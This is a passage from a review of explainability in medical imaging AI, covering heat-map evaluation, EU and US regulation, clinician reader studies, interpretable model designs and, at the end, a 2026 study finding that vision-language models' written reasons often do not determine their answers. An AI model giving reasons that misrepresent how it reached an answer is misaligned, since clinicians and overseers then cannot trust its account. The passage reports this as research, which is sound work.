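Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two readers agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. $1 - \kappa$ determines the class, with one set of thresholds for readers with equal experience and another for readers with different experience.

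| Class | Equal experience | Different experience | Explanation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explainable | 0–0.05 | 0–0.10 | None |
| Semi-explainable | 0.06–0.15 | 0.11–0.20 | Of individual predictions |
| Non-explainable | 0.16–0.25 | 0.21–0.30 | Of individual predictions and the whole model |
| New-patterns discovery | 0.26–0.40 | 0.31–0.40 | Both, plus a check of the new patterns |

Despite its name, the "non-explainable" class needs more explanation than the two above it. Another criterion is the complexity of the data, which ranges from a single two-dimensional image to a combination of several kinds of scan. If the criteria point to different classes, an expert decides. Mamalakis and colleagues place outlining organs on abdominal CT in the self-explainable class and most uses of AI in sepsis in the new-patterns class.

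A task's class depends on how common the disease is in the sample, as well as on how often experts disagree. Suppose two radiologists each call half of 100 X-rays positive and agree on 90. Chance agreement is 0.5, so $\kappa$ = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and $1 - \kappa$ = 0.2, which makes the task "non-explainable". Now suppose the disease is rarer, and each radiologist calls only 10 of the 100 positive. They still agree on 90, but chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so $\kappa$ falls to 0.08/0.18 = 0.44 and $1 - \kappa$ rises to 0.56. That value is outside the table, and Mamalakis and colleagues would attribute it to an annotation error or a flawed protocol.

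A more serious problem is that expert agreement on a task does not show how a network performs it. Radiologists may agree almost perfectly on which hearts are enlarged, while a network trained on X-rays from two hospitals learns to recognise which hospital an image came from. This scheme would class the task as needing no explanation, even though the network should be checked for shortcuts.

The paper's mathematics doesn't help to decide whether an explanation is correct. The paper defines a map as $z = g(x, y, f)$, any output of the same size as the image that a method computes from the image $x$, the prediction $y$ and the network $f$. A method that ignored all three inputs and always returned the average lesion mask would meet this definition.

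### The FDA researchers' scorecard

*Evaluating Explainability*, by Miguel Lago and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), goes further towards a practical test. It defines explainability as a model's ability to translate its internal reasoning into a form that humans can understand, and sets four criteria, to be applied in this order:

1. **Consistency:** does the explanation stay similar after small changes to the image, such as noise or a slight rotation?
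2. **Plausibility:** does it agree with what a human expert would mark?
3. **Fidelity:** is it faithful to the model?
4. **Usefulness:** does it help a clinician do the task better or faster?

A scorecard reports the results and describes the method, its intended users and task, its known failures, and how the developers validated it. The framework is research, not official FDA guidance. It sets no pass marks, so developers would have to justify their own for each application.

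Lago and colleagues applied the first three criteria to Eigen-CAM, which shows the dominant pattern in the feature maps, and Ablation-CAM, which switches features off and measures the effect. They used 150 synthetic mammograms, half with one lesion each, so they knew each lesion's exact location. The network had learned to detect lesions with a radius of 7 mm, and they tested it on 5 mm lesions to make the task harder.

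To test consistency, they varied the radiation dose and rotated the images. The network's accuracy stayed stable, but the similarity between the original and new heat maps fluctuated noticeably. To test plausibility, they compared a box around the hottest area with the lesion's true position, and Ablation-CAM did significantly better. They suggest that Eigen-CAM is less suited to small lesions because it summarizes the feature maps broadly.

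To test fidelity, they randomised layers of the network and, separately, erased the most strongly highlighted region of each image. Ablation-CAM again did better, since erasing the region it highlighted reduced the network's accuracy, while erasing Eigen-CAM's region largely did not. Randomising the layers also lowered accuracy, but that drop is not evidence about either map, because a network with random weights performs badly whichever method is used to explain it.

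One of their examples shows how easily a fidelity test can go wrong. After they erased the hottest region, the prediction stayed the same but the heat map changed a lot, and they count this as a sign of higher fidelity. In a deletion test, an unchanged prediction is evidence against the map, because the network evidently didn't need the region. The map may have changed only because its hottest region was gone.

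The order of the criteria is also questionable. Lago and colleagues sensibly want to save clinicians' time by requiring explanations to pass the first three criteria before clinicians look at them. But they also describe a map that correctly exposes a flawed classifier by highlighting patient information in the background, and that map would be rejected as implausible before its fidelity was tested. The order also conflicts with their advice to evaluate plausibility and fidelity independently. Jin and colleagues put truthfulness before plausibility, which would keep such a map.

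They did not test usefulness, which requires medical professionals to do the task with and without the explanation.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the deployer, which in medicine is usually a hospital or clinic, to interpret their output and use it appropriately. A system's instructions must state its accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, describe any technical capabilities that help explain its output. Most diagnostic imaging software is likely to count as high-risk, because the category includes medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale.

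The words "where applicable" mean that Article 13 doesn't oblige a manufacturer to build in an explanation. If the software includes a heat map, the instructions should describe it. A hospital could reasonably argue that a misleading map breaches the article by making the output harder to interpret correctly, but the article contains no test of faithfulness that would show whether the hospital is right.

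Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person subject to it must believe that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment. Medical devices come under Annex I, so a patient whose X-ray was read by a neural network usually has no such right. Annex III does include emergency patient triage, which might cover some imaging software. Even then, a heat map alone would hardly be enough, because it doesn't show the system's role in the decision or how the doctor interpreted its output.

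In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 13 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to medical devices and other products in Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

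According to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 except for certain listed parts, which do not include Article 86. The right in Article 86 therefore formally exists already. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk under Annex III don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

The high-risk rules will cover products already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Union also allowed the Commission to limit particular requirements where product law, such as the rules for medical devices, already offers equivalent protection. Article 13 could therefore apply more narrowly to medical imaging than its text suggests.

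The Act doesn't define "explanation". One of its introductory recitals describes transparency partly in terms of "explainability", but leaves that word undefined too.

### What US rules require

In June 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding guiding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. They define explainability as the degree to which a person can understand an explanation of the device's logic, meaning how it reached a result or the basis for a decision. Under the principles, developers should communicate that logic when it is available, along with the device's intended use, development and performance. A heat map could be part of this information, but the principles neither require one nor describe how to check it.

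The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices takes a similar approach. It recommends that developers describe the device's inputs, outputs, performance and limitations, and includes an example of a model card, a short standard summary of such information. FDA guidance, whether draft or final, consists of recommendations. Rizzo and colleagues overstate what the agency asks for when they call faithful explanations "a key component in meeting regulatory standards".

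The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 is the closest US law comes to requiring an explanation. It exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device if the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so adding a heat map, however faithful, wouldn't free a network from device regulation.

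A heat map can, however, affect which device rules apply. The FDA's regulation for radiology triage software, the kind that moves urgent scans up the queue, covers only products that don't mark or highlight a location in the original image. Software that directs a clinician's attention to suspicious areas can instead be classed as a medical image analyser, and its developer must then test whether it improves readers' performance. Under these binding rules, a highlighted region counts as a pointer to possible disease, and the developer doesn't have to show that it explains the network's output.

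## Do heat maps help clinicians decide?

A reader study, in which clinicians judge cases with and without an aid, is the most direct way to find out whether heat maps improve diagnosis, but a poorly designed one can easily lead to the wrong conclusion.

### What a reader study has to compare

A heat map normally comes with the network's answer, so comparing unaided clinicians with clinicians who see both can't separate the map's effect from the answer's. A study needs to measure how well clinicians decide alone, with the answer, and with both the answer and the map. The difference between the last two results is the effect of adding the map.

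The study also needs cases that the network gets wrong. Suppose a network correctly says whether pneumonia is present on 80 of 100 X-rays. Doctors accept its answer 85% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, so they diagnose 68 + 8 = 76 patients correctly. With a heat map, the two rates rise to 90% and 75%. The doctors now diagnose 72 + 5 = 77 patients correctly, a gain of one point, even though they accept 15 wrong answers instead of 12. A study that used only the 80 cases the network got right would show a gain of five points. At a hospital where the network was right 60% of the time, the same acceptance rates would mean that the map lowered accuracy from 67% to 64%.

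The order of the readings can also affect the results. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, a 2026 study, three radiologists read 912 CT images without heat maps and then again with Grad-CAM. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and their reading time fell by about a quarter. But by the second reading they had already seen every image, so familiarity could explain some or all of both improvements.

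### How much does the map add to the answer?

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies that asked people, nearly always clinicians, to evaluate explanations of medical images. Of these, 37 included heat maps or other attributions. The median study had ten participants, and the reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias.

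Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured clinical decisions, the reviewers classed 23 as showing a positive effect. This count overstates the benefit of explanations, because it includes studies where the benefit came from the AI's answer. One of the 23 is a 2024 study by Jin and colleagues, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans to grade gliomas. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the network's answer and 88.5% with a SmoothGrad map as well. The 0.8-point gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and 31% of the decisions that the neurosurgeons changed because of the explanation got worse.

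An earlier study of diabetic eye disease found a similar pattern. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019), ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 retinal photographs. For moderate or worse disease, Ophthalmology 360 gives their accuracy as 79% unaided, 88% with the network's grade and 89% with the grade and a heat map. These figures are probably sensitivities, the share of diseased eyes detected, since the summary mentions specificity separately. Google Research's *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* says the study shows how explanations can increase doctors' accuracy and confidence, but the grade alone accounted for nine of the ten percentage points gained. Singh and colleagues add that the ophthalmologists were less accurate with assistance for patients without the disease.

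*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible. An ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 5.2) and by 4.4 points with them (2.0 to 6.9). The intervals overlap so much that the 1.5-point difference could easily be due to chance.

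Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find a significant benefit. Their 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles, first with only an AI's answer and then with explanations added. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose by 2.8 percentage points with the explanations, or less than half an image per dermatologist. With them, 34 dermatologists did better and 20 did worse. The dermatologists also always saw the explanations on a second look at the same images.

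Their system also differs from an ordinary heat map because the researchers trained it on features that dermatologists had marked and named, and it displays a written reason along with the relevant region.

| Task and readers | Alone | With the AI's answer | With the answer and an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease, 10 ophthalmologists | 79% | 88% | 89% |
| Glioma grade, 35 neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
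| Respiratory failure, 457 clinicians, ordinary AI | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Melanoma, 76 dermatologists | Not measured | 79.9% | 82.7% |

Explanations produced small gains in all four of these studies, but other studies found no gain or a loss. Ud Din and colleagues describe a crossover study in which colour-coded saliency maps did not improve the accuracy of 16 readers in orthopaedics. In Rezaeian and colleagues' 2025 study of breast cancer diagnosis, 28 clinicians became less accurate as the AI's output grew more detailed, from a simple answer to confidence scores and maps of the tumour's location.

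*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review that goes beyond imaging, counted 13 studies of how explanations affect performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. This count ignores the sizes of the studies and their effects, but Ud Din and colleagues judged the imaging studies too different for a meta-analysis. The recent meta-analysis *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies of clinicians with and without AI. Sensitivity rose from 0.66 to 0.79 and specificity from 0.82 to 0.87, though the overall difference was not statistically significant. The meta-analysis measured AI help as a whole, so it can't show what explanations contributed.

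### Arrows and boxes drawn by radiologists

Some of the most favourable results come from experiments in which no network produced the explanation. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed 223 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. They told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a radiologist, but a senior radiologist had prepared all of it, including the explanatory arrows on half of the X-rays.

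The analysis covers six of the cases. Arrows improved the average performance of internal and emergency medicine physicians by 5.7%, which was statistically significant, and that of radiologists by 3.4%, which was not. The paper's title emphasises the benefit to non-specialists, but this difference in significance doesn't show that the arrows helped them more than radiologists. The radiologists were already very accurate, so they had less room to improve.

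A bigger limitation is that all the advice was correct. Gaube and colleagues counted a diagnosis as accurate if the physician agreed with the advice, so they couldn't distinguish accuracy from compliance. The arrows may have helped physicians see the abnormality, or they may have made the advice more persuasive. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also tested only correct advice.

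In a randomised experiment in 2024, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was wrong for two of the X-rays. Radiologists had prepared the explanations that came with the advice. Half were "local" explanations, which drew a box around the suspicious area, and half were "global" ones, which compared the X-ray with a typical example of the suggested disease.

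When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes were correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw typical examples. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, and the difference was not significant. Physicians also agreed more quickly with advice that came with a box, whether or not the advice was right. All the advice came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind is better than none.

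### Can a map help a doctor reject a wrong answer?

In principle, a heat map could warn a doctor that the network is wrong. *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study of bowel polyps, found that four AI algorithms were more accurate when the heat map covered more of the polyp. A doctor could be more suspicious of an answer whose map mostly misses the polyp. But this is an association between the map's position and the algorithms' accuracy, and getting doctors to act on it is harder than finding it.

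Jabbour and colleagues tested this by showing each clinician three cases with predictions from models they had deliberately biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and the explanations highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team thought these explanations were obvious and expected clinicians to notice that the model was faulty.

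In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, heat maps mostly did not offset the harm from biased predictions. Those predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without maps and by 9.1 points with them. The maps' apparent benefit was 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they could have undone more than half of the harm or made it worse. The study's conclusion that explanations did not mitigate the harm is therefore slightly too strong. Even at the upper end of the interval, though, clinicians would be less accurate than they were on their own.

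If we take the averages at face value, AI without maps would do more harm than good overall once more than about a fifth of its predictions were as biased as these. With maps, the limit would be about a third. The difference between the two limits is uncertain because the effects of the maps are uncertain.

It's not clear why the clinicians missed such obvious warnings. Many may not have known how to read a heat map. They could also have taken a highlighted bone for a harmless flaw in the map. That would be reasonable, because maps often miss the lesion even when the network is right, which makes a strange map only a weak sign that the network is wrong.

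Other studies found similar results. Ud Din and colleagues cite an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heat maps, with or without added descriptions, did not reduce the radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions, although here too the researchers had designed the explanations by hand. In a smaller study, ten clinicians accepted 86% of an AI's deliberately wrong predictions, whichever kind of explanation they saw. An eye-tracking study found that physicians did not look at explanations more when the advice was unsafe.

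Explanations designed to make doctors consider alternatives may work better, but the evidence for them is limited. With one design, which shows similar past cases instead of a map, the accuracy of 16 readers rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Another, which shows evidence for and against a diagnosis, improved the accuracy of ten clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues call explanations of this general type example-based and consider them the most consistently positive in their review. However, the evidence they call strongest comes from 118 participants who were not medical experts, and it covers trust, satisfaction and understanding.

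The format of written explanations from large language models also matters. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports a 2026 experiment in which step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

### Trust, confidence and speed

Clinicians tend to like explanations. In Ud Din and colleagues' review, 24 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured trust or confidence found an increase. Only six explicitly tested safety, for example by including wrong predictions, and two of those found a benefit. An older review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, found that explanations increased trust in four of seven imaging studies.

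*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* notes, however, that in two studies trust fell when the explanation accompanied incorrect advice. A good explanation should have this effect, but it would count as a failure if explanations were judged by average trust scores.

Trust and confidence can also change independently of accuracy. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested an earlier version of the melanoma system in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. The study included 116 clinicians, according to *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*. Explanations significantly increased the clinicians' confidence and their trust in the system compared with AI that gave no explanation, but Chanda and colleagues' main conclusions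 do not include a gain in accuracy over that AI. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose with the arrows but confidence hardly changed. In the breast cancer study, more detailed explanations lowered accuracy without affecting trust.

Clinicians can misjudge how well they understand an explanation, so asking them is not a reliable test. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood six kinds of AI output. A hospital that chose software from satisfaction ratings could therefore choose a tool that made its doctors less accurate without anyone noticing.

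The evidence on speed is mixed. The ophthalmologists in Sayres and colleagues' study took longer with assistance, though their reading time fell as they gained experience, and fell most with the heat maps. In the experiment with 220 physicians, those who saw boxes spent about 19 seconds on correct advice, and those who saw typical examples spent 23. The physicians who saw boxes may have saved some of that time by checking less, since they were just as quick when the advice was wrong.

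Some developers limit the extra reading time by showing fewer maps. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* describes a system that marks the photograph only when it detects disease. This seems sensible for a busy screening programme, but doctors get no explanation when the system misses a diseased eye.

### Why helpful and faithful maps can differ

An explanation can improve clinicians' decisions without being faithful. The arrows in Gaube and colleagues' study improved performance even though no neural network was involved.

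Such a pointer may hide the network's mistakes. If a network that detects pneumothorax relies on the chest drain, an arrow to the edge of the lung would help the radiologist find the right place, but would also give the false impression that the network had used that region.

A faithful map may not help a doctor decide. If a network mistakes a harmless scar for a tumour, a faithful map highlights the scar. The doctor looks there, sees something, and may become more convinced that the network is right. Chanda and colleagues (2024) call the underlying problem an "interpretability gap". Because a map shows only a location, dermatologists tend to fill in the reason themselves. If they find a suspicious feature in the highlighted area, they assume that the network used it.

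A faithful map can also be redundant. A radiologist who has seen the opacity and knows that the network predicted pneumonia learns little from a red patch over it. The map would be more informative if it highlighted something else, but Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that many clinicians wouldn't know how to interpret it.

Different types of explanation may also help users catch different errors. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a 2026 study of cancer staging, one type let users check individual lesions but did not help them assess the reasoning that led from those lesions to a stage. The type closest to clinical reasoning generated the most trust, but it also took more mental effort to use.

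### Outside the experiment

Most of this evidence comes from clinicians who read a few selected cases on a screen and knew that their answers would not affect any patient. Gaube and colleagues, for example, analysed six cases. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers and students used their own devices and saw one image at a time, and their accuracy was lower than expected.

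The participants are often not specialists in reading images. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study were not radiologists, who might have understood the maps better. But in many hospitals, physicians without radiology training have to read X-rays at night and at weekends, so results for non-specialists are still relevant. Maps that researchers have drawn, selected or simplified are a more serious limitation, because they are likely to be clearer than those real software produces.

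Only four of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed took place in real or nearly real clinical practice. In one, by Carlile and colleagues, an emergency department used an AI with Grad-CAM maps to read chest X-rays for COVID-19. The reviewers report that its 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses. Another study, of narrowed neck arteries, found a significant improvement across three centres. As the review describes them, neither study separated the effect of the explanation from that of the AI.

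*AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 review by Ud Din and colleagues, covers 20 studies of AI for imaging at the bedside or in local clinics. Only two of the studies showed explanations to the software's users, and neither tested whether users understood the explanations or decided differently because of them. The reviewers also found no study that followed clinicians long enough to learn whether they get better at recognising misleading explanations or stop looking at explanations altogether.

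## Should medicine ask for explanations at all?

A patient benefits from a correct diagnosis whether or not anyone can explain how the network reached it. In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam called current approaches to explainable AI in health care a "false hope". According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), the three researchers accept that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour, but argue that users often can't judge whether an explanation for a single patient makes sense and fall back on intuition. They would rely instead on validation, which means testing a system thoroughly on new patients, ideally at several hospitals.

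The reader studies mostly support those who doubt that medicine should require explanations, since heat maps added little to the network's answer and did not reliably help clinicians reject wrong answers. Validation also exposed the weakness of Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network, which did much worse on X-rays from a hospital it had not been trained on. However, such a test shows only that something is wrong, and it misses any shortcut that also works on the new hospital's images.

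### Drugs that nobody can explain

The philosopher Alex London made an influential case for accuracy over explanation in 2019. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) treat him as a figurehead for that side of the debate. They reviewed 34 papers and found no consensus, nor any trend towards one.

London argues that doctors often don't know why a treatment works, and that careful testing is usually more reliable than theory. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that this theory was false. Other authors in the review cite lithium and acetaminophen, which doctors prescribe without fully understanding how the drugs work.

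Critics reply that the results of a drug trial carry over to other hospitals better than a network's accuracy does. They cite a network for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many of the photographs from a poorly lit hospital in Thailand. Blackman and Veerapen answer that this is a problem with the algorithm and its training data, which developers can describe without explaining each output. They are right that a heat map would not have solved the problem, but the example also means that one successful trial is weaker evidence for a network than for a drug.

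Cinà and colleagues reject the comparison with drugs for a different reason. Medicine already requires more understanding of some tools than of others. Only specialists may operate X-ray machines, for example, because the operator has to control the ways they can fail. They also think testing and explanation can be used together. Trials are slow and expensive, so developers could use explanations to discard implausible models before running one.

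Their defence is much weaker for heat maps than for other explanations. They concede that a pixel has no meaning by itself, so when a map highlights a kidney, the viewer can't tell whether the network responded to the kidney or to something else in that area. Their example of a useful explanation for a single patient comes from health records, where an input such as "glucose" has a clear meaning.

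### Consent, responsibility and errors

Some defenders of explanation argue that patients can't give informed consent if nobody can tell them how the network reached its diagnosis. Blackman and Veerapen reply that consent requires knowing the risks and benefits, not the mechanisms. Doctors already treat diseases of unknown cause and make some diagnoses by ruling out the alternatives. But a doctor who diagnoses by exclusion can at least tell the patient which diseases the tests ruled out, while a network that outputs only a probability gives the doctor nothing similar to pass on.

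One argument for asking for explanations is that doctors remain accountable for decisions they may be unable to justify. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care*, an essay on British medicine, stresses that clinicians must explain their reasoning as well as produce good outcomes. Human judgement is opaque too, but *AI in Cardiac Imaging* points out that people can question a colleague about a decision.

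Blackman and Veerapen compare networks to clinical guidelines. About half of the recommendations in these guidelines are based only on expert opinion, and doctors use the guidelines but depart from them when they see fit. However, a guideline usually states which patients it covers, so a doctor can check whether it applies. For networks, Blackman and Veerapen suggest comparing the patient with the training data. This could reveal that the patient's age group is missing from the data, but not that the network relies on a chest drain in the image.

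Explanations might also help people find errors. One well-known model rated patients with asthma as less likely to die of pneumonia, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. London replies that the model correctly predicted the risk under normal care and that people should use it only for that. But people have to notice the pattern before they can know which uses to rule out.

Blackman and Veerapen conclude that the arguments so far don't show that explanations are necessary when a clinician makes the decision. They are persuaded by the case against fully automatic decisions by unexplained systems. They also cite evidence that clinicians struggle to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones, even with explanations. That evidence weakens the case for explanations, but also their own position, because it means a clinician's involvement is a limited safeguard.

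### Rudin's case for models that people can follow

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that high-stakes decisions call for models people can understand directly, rather than black-box models with or without post hoc explanations. If a post hoc explanation matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know when.

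This is a good argument against LIME, which approximates the network with a simpler model. It is weaker against occlusion, which correctly measures how the output changes when a patch is covered, so the error comes from reading too much into the result. Rudin also objects that saliency maps show where the network found relevant information but not how it used it. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look almost identical.

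*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make clinicians who work with AI more accurate and help them justify their decisions. Critics quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* say such explanations produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version, in which the deployer must prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. Nobody could prove that for chest X-rays, so the stricter version would in effect ban black boxes for that task. Rudin also suggests a milder rule requiring companies to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. That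 seems more workable, and it would produce evidence that is now missing.

The dispute is partly about whether interpretability costs accuracy. Blackman and Veerapen argue that it can't improve the best achievable result. If $F$ is the set of all possible models, $E$ the explainable ones and $A(f)$ the accuracy of model $f$, then

$$\max_{f\in E}A(f)\le\max_{f\in F}A(f)$$

This is true, but the two sides may be equal, and training rarely finds the best possible model. The argument also doesn't apply to heat maps, because adding one to a trained network doesn't change its predictions.

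Rudin calls it a myth that a model must be less accurate to be understandable. She argues that when many different models are about equally accurate, at least one is probably understandable. Most of her evidence comes from tables of data. For example, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs. She has much less evidence for images, so it is uncertain how far her claim holds for scans.

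### Outlining the disease directly

If a radiologist wants to know where the disease is, developers can train a network to output the location. Hartsock, Koutsoubis and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI in Radiology*, describe the two usual designs. A segmentation network such as U-Net outlines the disease by labelling each pixel, while a detection network draws a box around each finding and names it. Arun and colleagues recommend such networks for localisation, and their own networks located disease better than any heat map they tested.

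An outline can also make the diagnosis itself easy to check. Suppose a network outlines the heart and the chest on an X-ray, and the software divides the heart's width by the chest's. If the widths are 16 cm and 30 cm, the ratio is 0.53, which is above 0.5, the usual threshold for an enlarged heart. A radiologist can confirm the ratio by measuring both widths with a ruler.

The main drawback of training a network to outline disease is the time experts must spend outlining it on many training images. The network's outline doesn't show how it found the disease, and it might still use a chest drain as a clue to which lung has collapsed. If a separate classifier makes the diagnosis, the outline doesn't explain that classifier at all.

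### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first estimates signs that a doctor would recognise, then bases its diagnosis only on those estimates. For a lung nodule, the signs might be an irregular margin, $m$, and calcification, $k$, each scored from 0 to 1, and the cancer score might be

$$s = 4m - 3k - 1$$

With $m = 0.9$ and $k = 0.1$, the score is 2.3 and the probability of cancer is 91%. A radiologist who sees that the margin is actually smooth can set $m$ to 0, which lowers the score to −1.3 and the probability to 21%. Heat maps don't let radiologists correct a prediction in this way.

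Koh and colleagues, who introduced the name in 2020, found that these models were about as accurate as ordinary networks at grading arthritis on knee X-rays. However, the concept scores can carry other information, a problem known as leakage. Suppose the network gives irregular margins a score of 0.90 at one hospital and 0.94 at another, where more nodules are cancerous. A radiologist would read both scores as "irregular", but the final step can use the difference to tell which hospital the scan came from. Training both steps together encourages leakage because the extra information makes the predictions more accurate.

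Rounding each score to 0 or 1 removes most of this hidden information, but it can reduce accuracy if the list of signs is incomplete. If 100 nodules have identical rounded scores and 70 of them are benign, no final step can classify more than 70 correctly. Rounding also can't guarantee that the network based its margin score on the margin itself. The weights in the final formula can also mislead, since a sign may have a large one only because it cancels noise in another sign.

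### Prototype networks

A prototype network compares parts of a new image with prototypes, which are parts of training images that it selected as typical of each class. The class score is a weighted sum of the similarities. If an X-ray has a similarity of 0.9 to a prototype with weight 2 and 0.2 to one with weight 1, the score is 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 = 2. The software shows each matching pair of parts, so the user can see which training images contributed to the score.

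Rudin reports that these networks are harder to train but have been about as accurate as the networks they were built from. She uses a sparrow as her example, but researchers have also developed a prototype tree for chest X-rays.

She considers the displayed similarities faithful because they are the model's actual computation. The model does sum these similarities, but a viewer still has to guess why it counts two patches as similar. A radiologist might see the same lung edge in both, while the network matched their exposure. The network compares cells of a late feature map, and each cell depends on a large part of the image, so something outside the patch may cause the match. One advantage over heat maps is that the prototypes are fixed after training, so a developer can look through all of them once and might notice that a prototype for pneumothorax shows a chest drain.

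### Calibrated uncertainty

A network is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the disease occurs. Of 100 patients to whom it gives a probability of 80%, about 80 should have the disease. Many networks are overconfident, and a common correction divides every score by a constant $T$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s/T}}$$

Developers choose $T$ using images kept out of training. With $T = 2$, a score of 3 gives a probability of 82% instead of 95%. The patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. A hospital can then send uncertain cases to a second radiologist.

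Calibration does not show that the network uses sensible evidence. In Zech and colleagues' images, pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than at the other. A model that ignored the lungs and gave every X-ray its hospital's pneumonia rate as the probability would be perfectly calibrated on those images. Its probabilities would be wrong if the disease became more or less common.

### Written reasons

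Newer systems combine an image network with a language model and can write out their reasons before they answer. A radiologist learns more from a sentence about a dense mass in the right lower lobe than from a red patch on a saliency map. But the system may have written the sentence to fit an answer it would have given anyway.

Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested this by editing the reasons that two models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, gave when answering questions about X-rays, CT and MRI scans. After the model wrote its reasons for each question, another language model changed one clinical detail, such as "left" to "right", and recorded the answer that the edited text implied. The researchers then inserted the edited text as if the original model had just written it, and let that model finish its response.

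LLaVA-Med gave the answer implied by the reasons in 73.5% of the eligible cases, and MedGemma did so in 61.6%. Rewording the reasons without changing their clinical meaning rarely altered the answers, so the models were responding to the content. But in the remaining cases, the answer did not follow from the reasons directly before it. Both models were least responsive to changes between left and right, which is worrying because confusing the two can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong lung.

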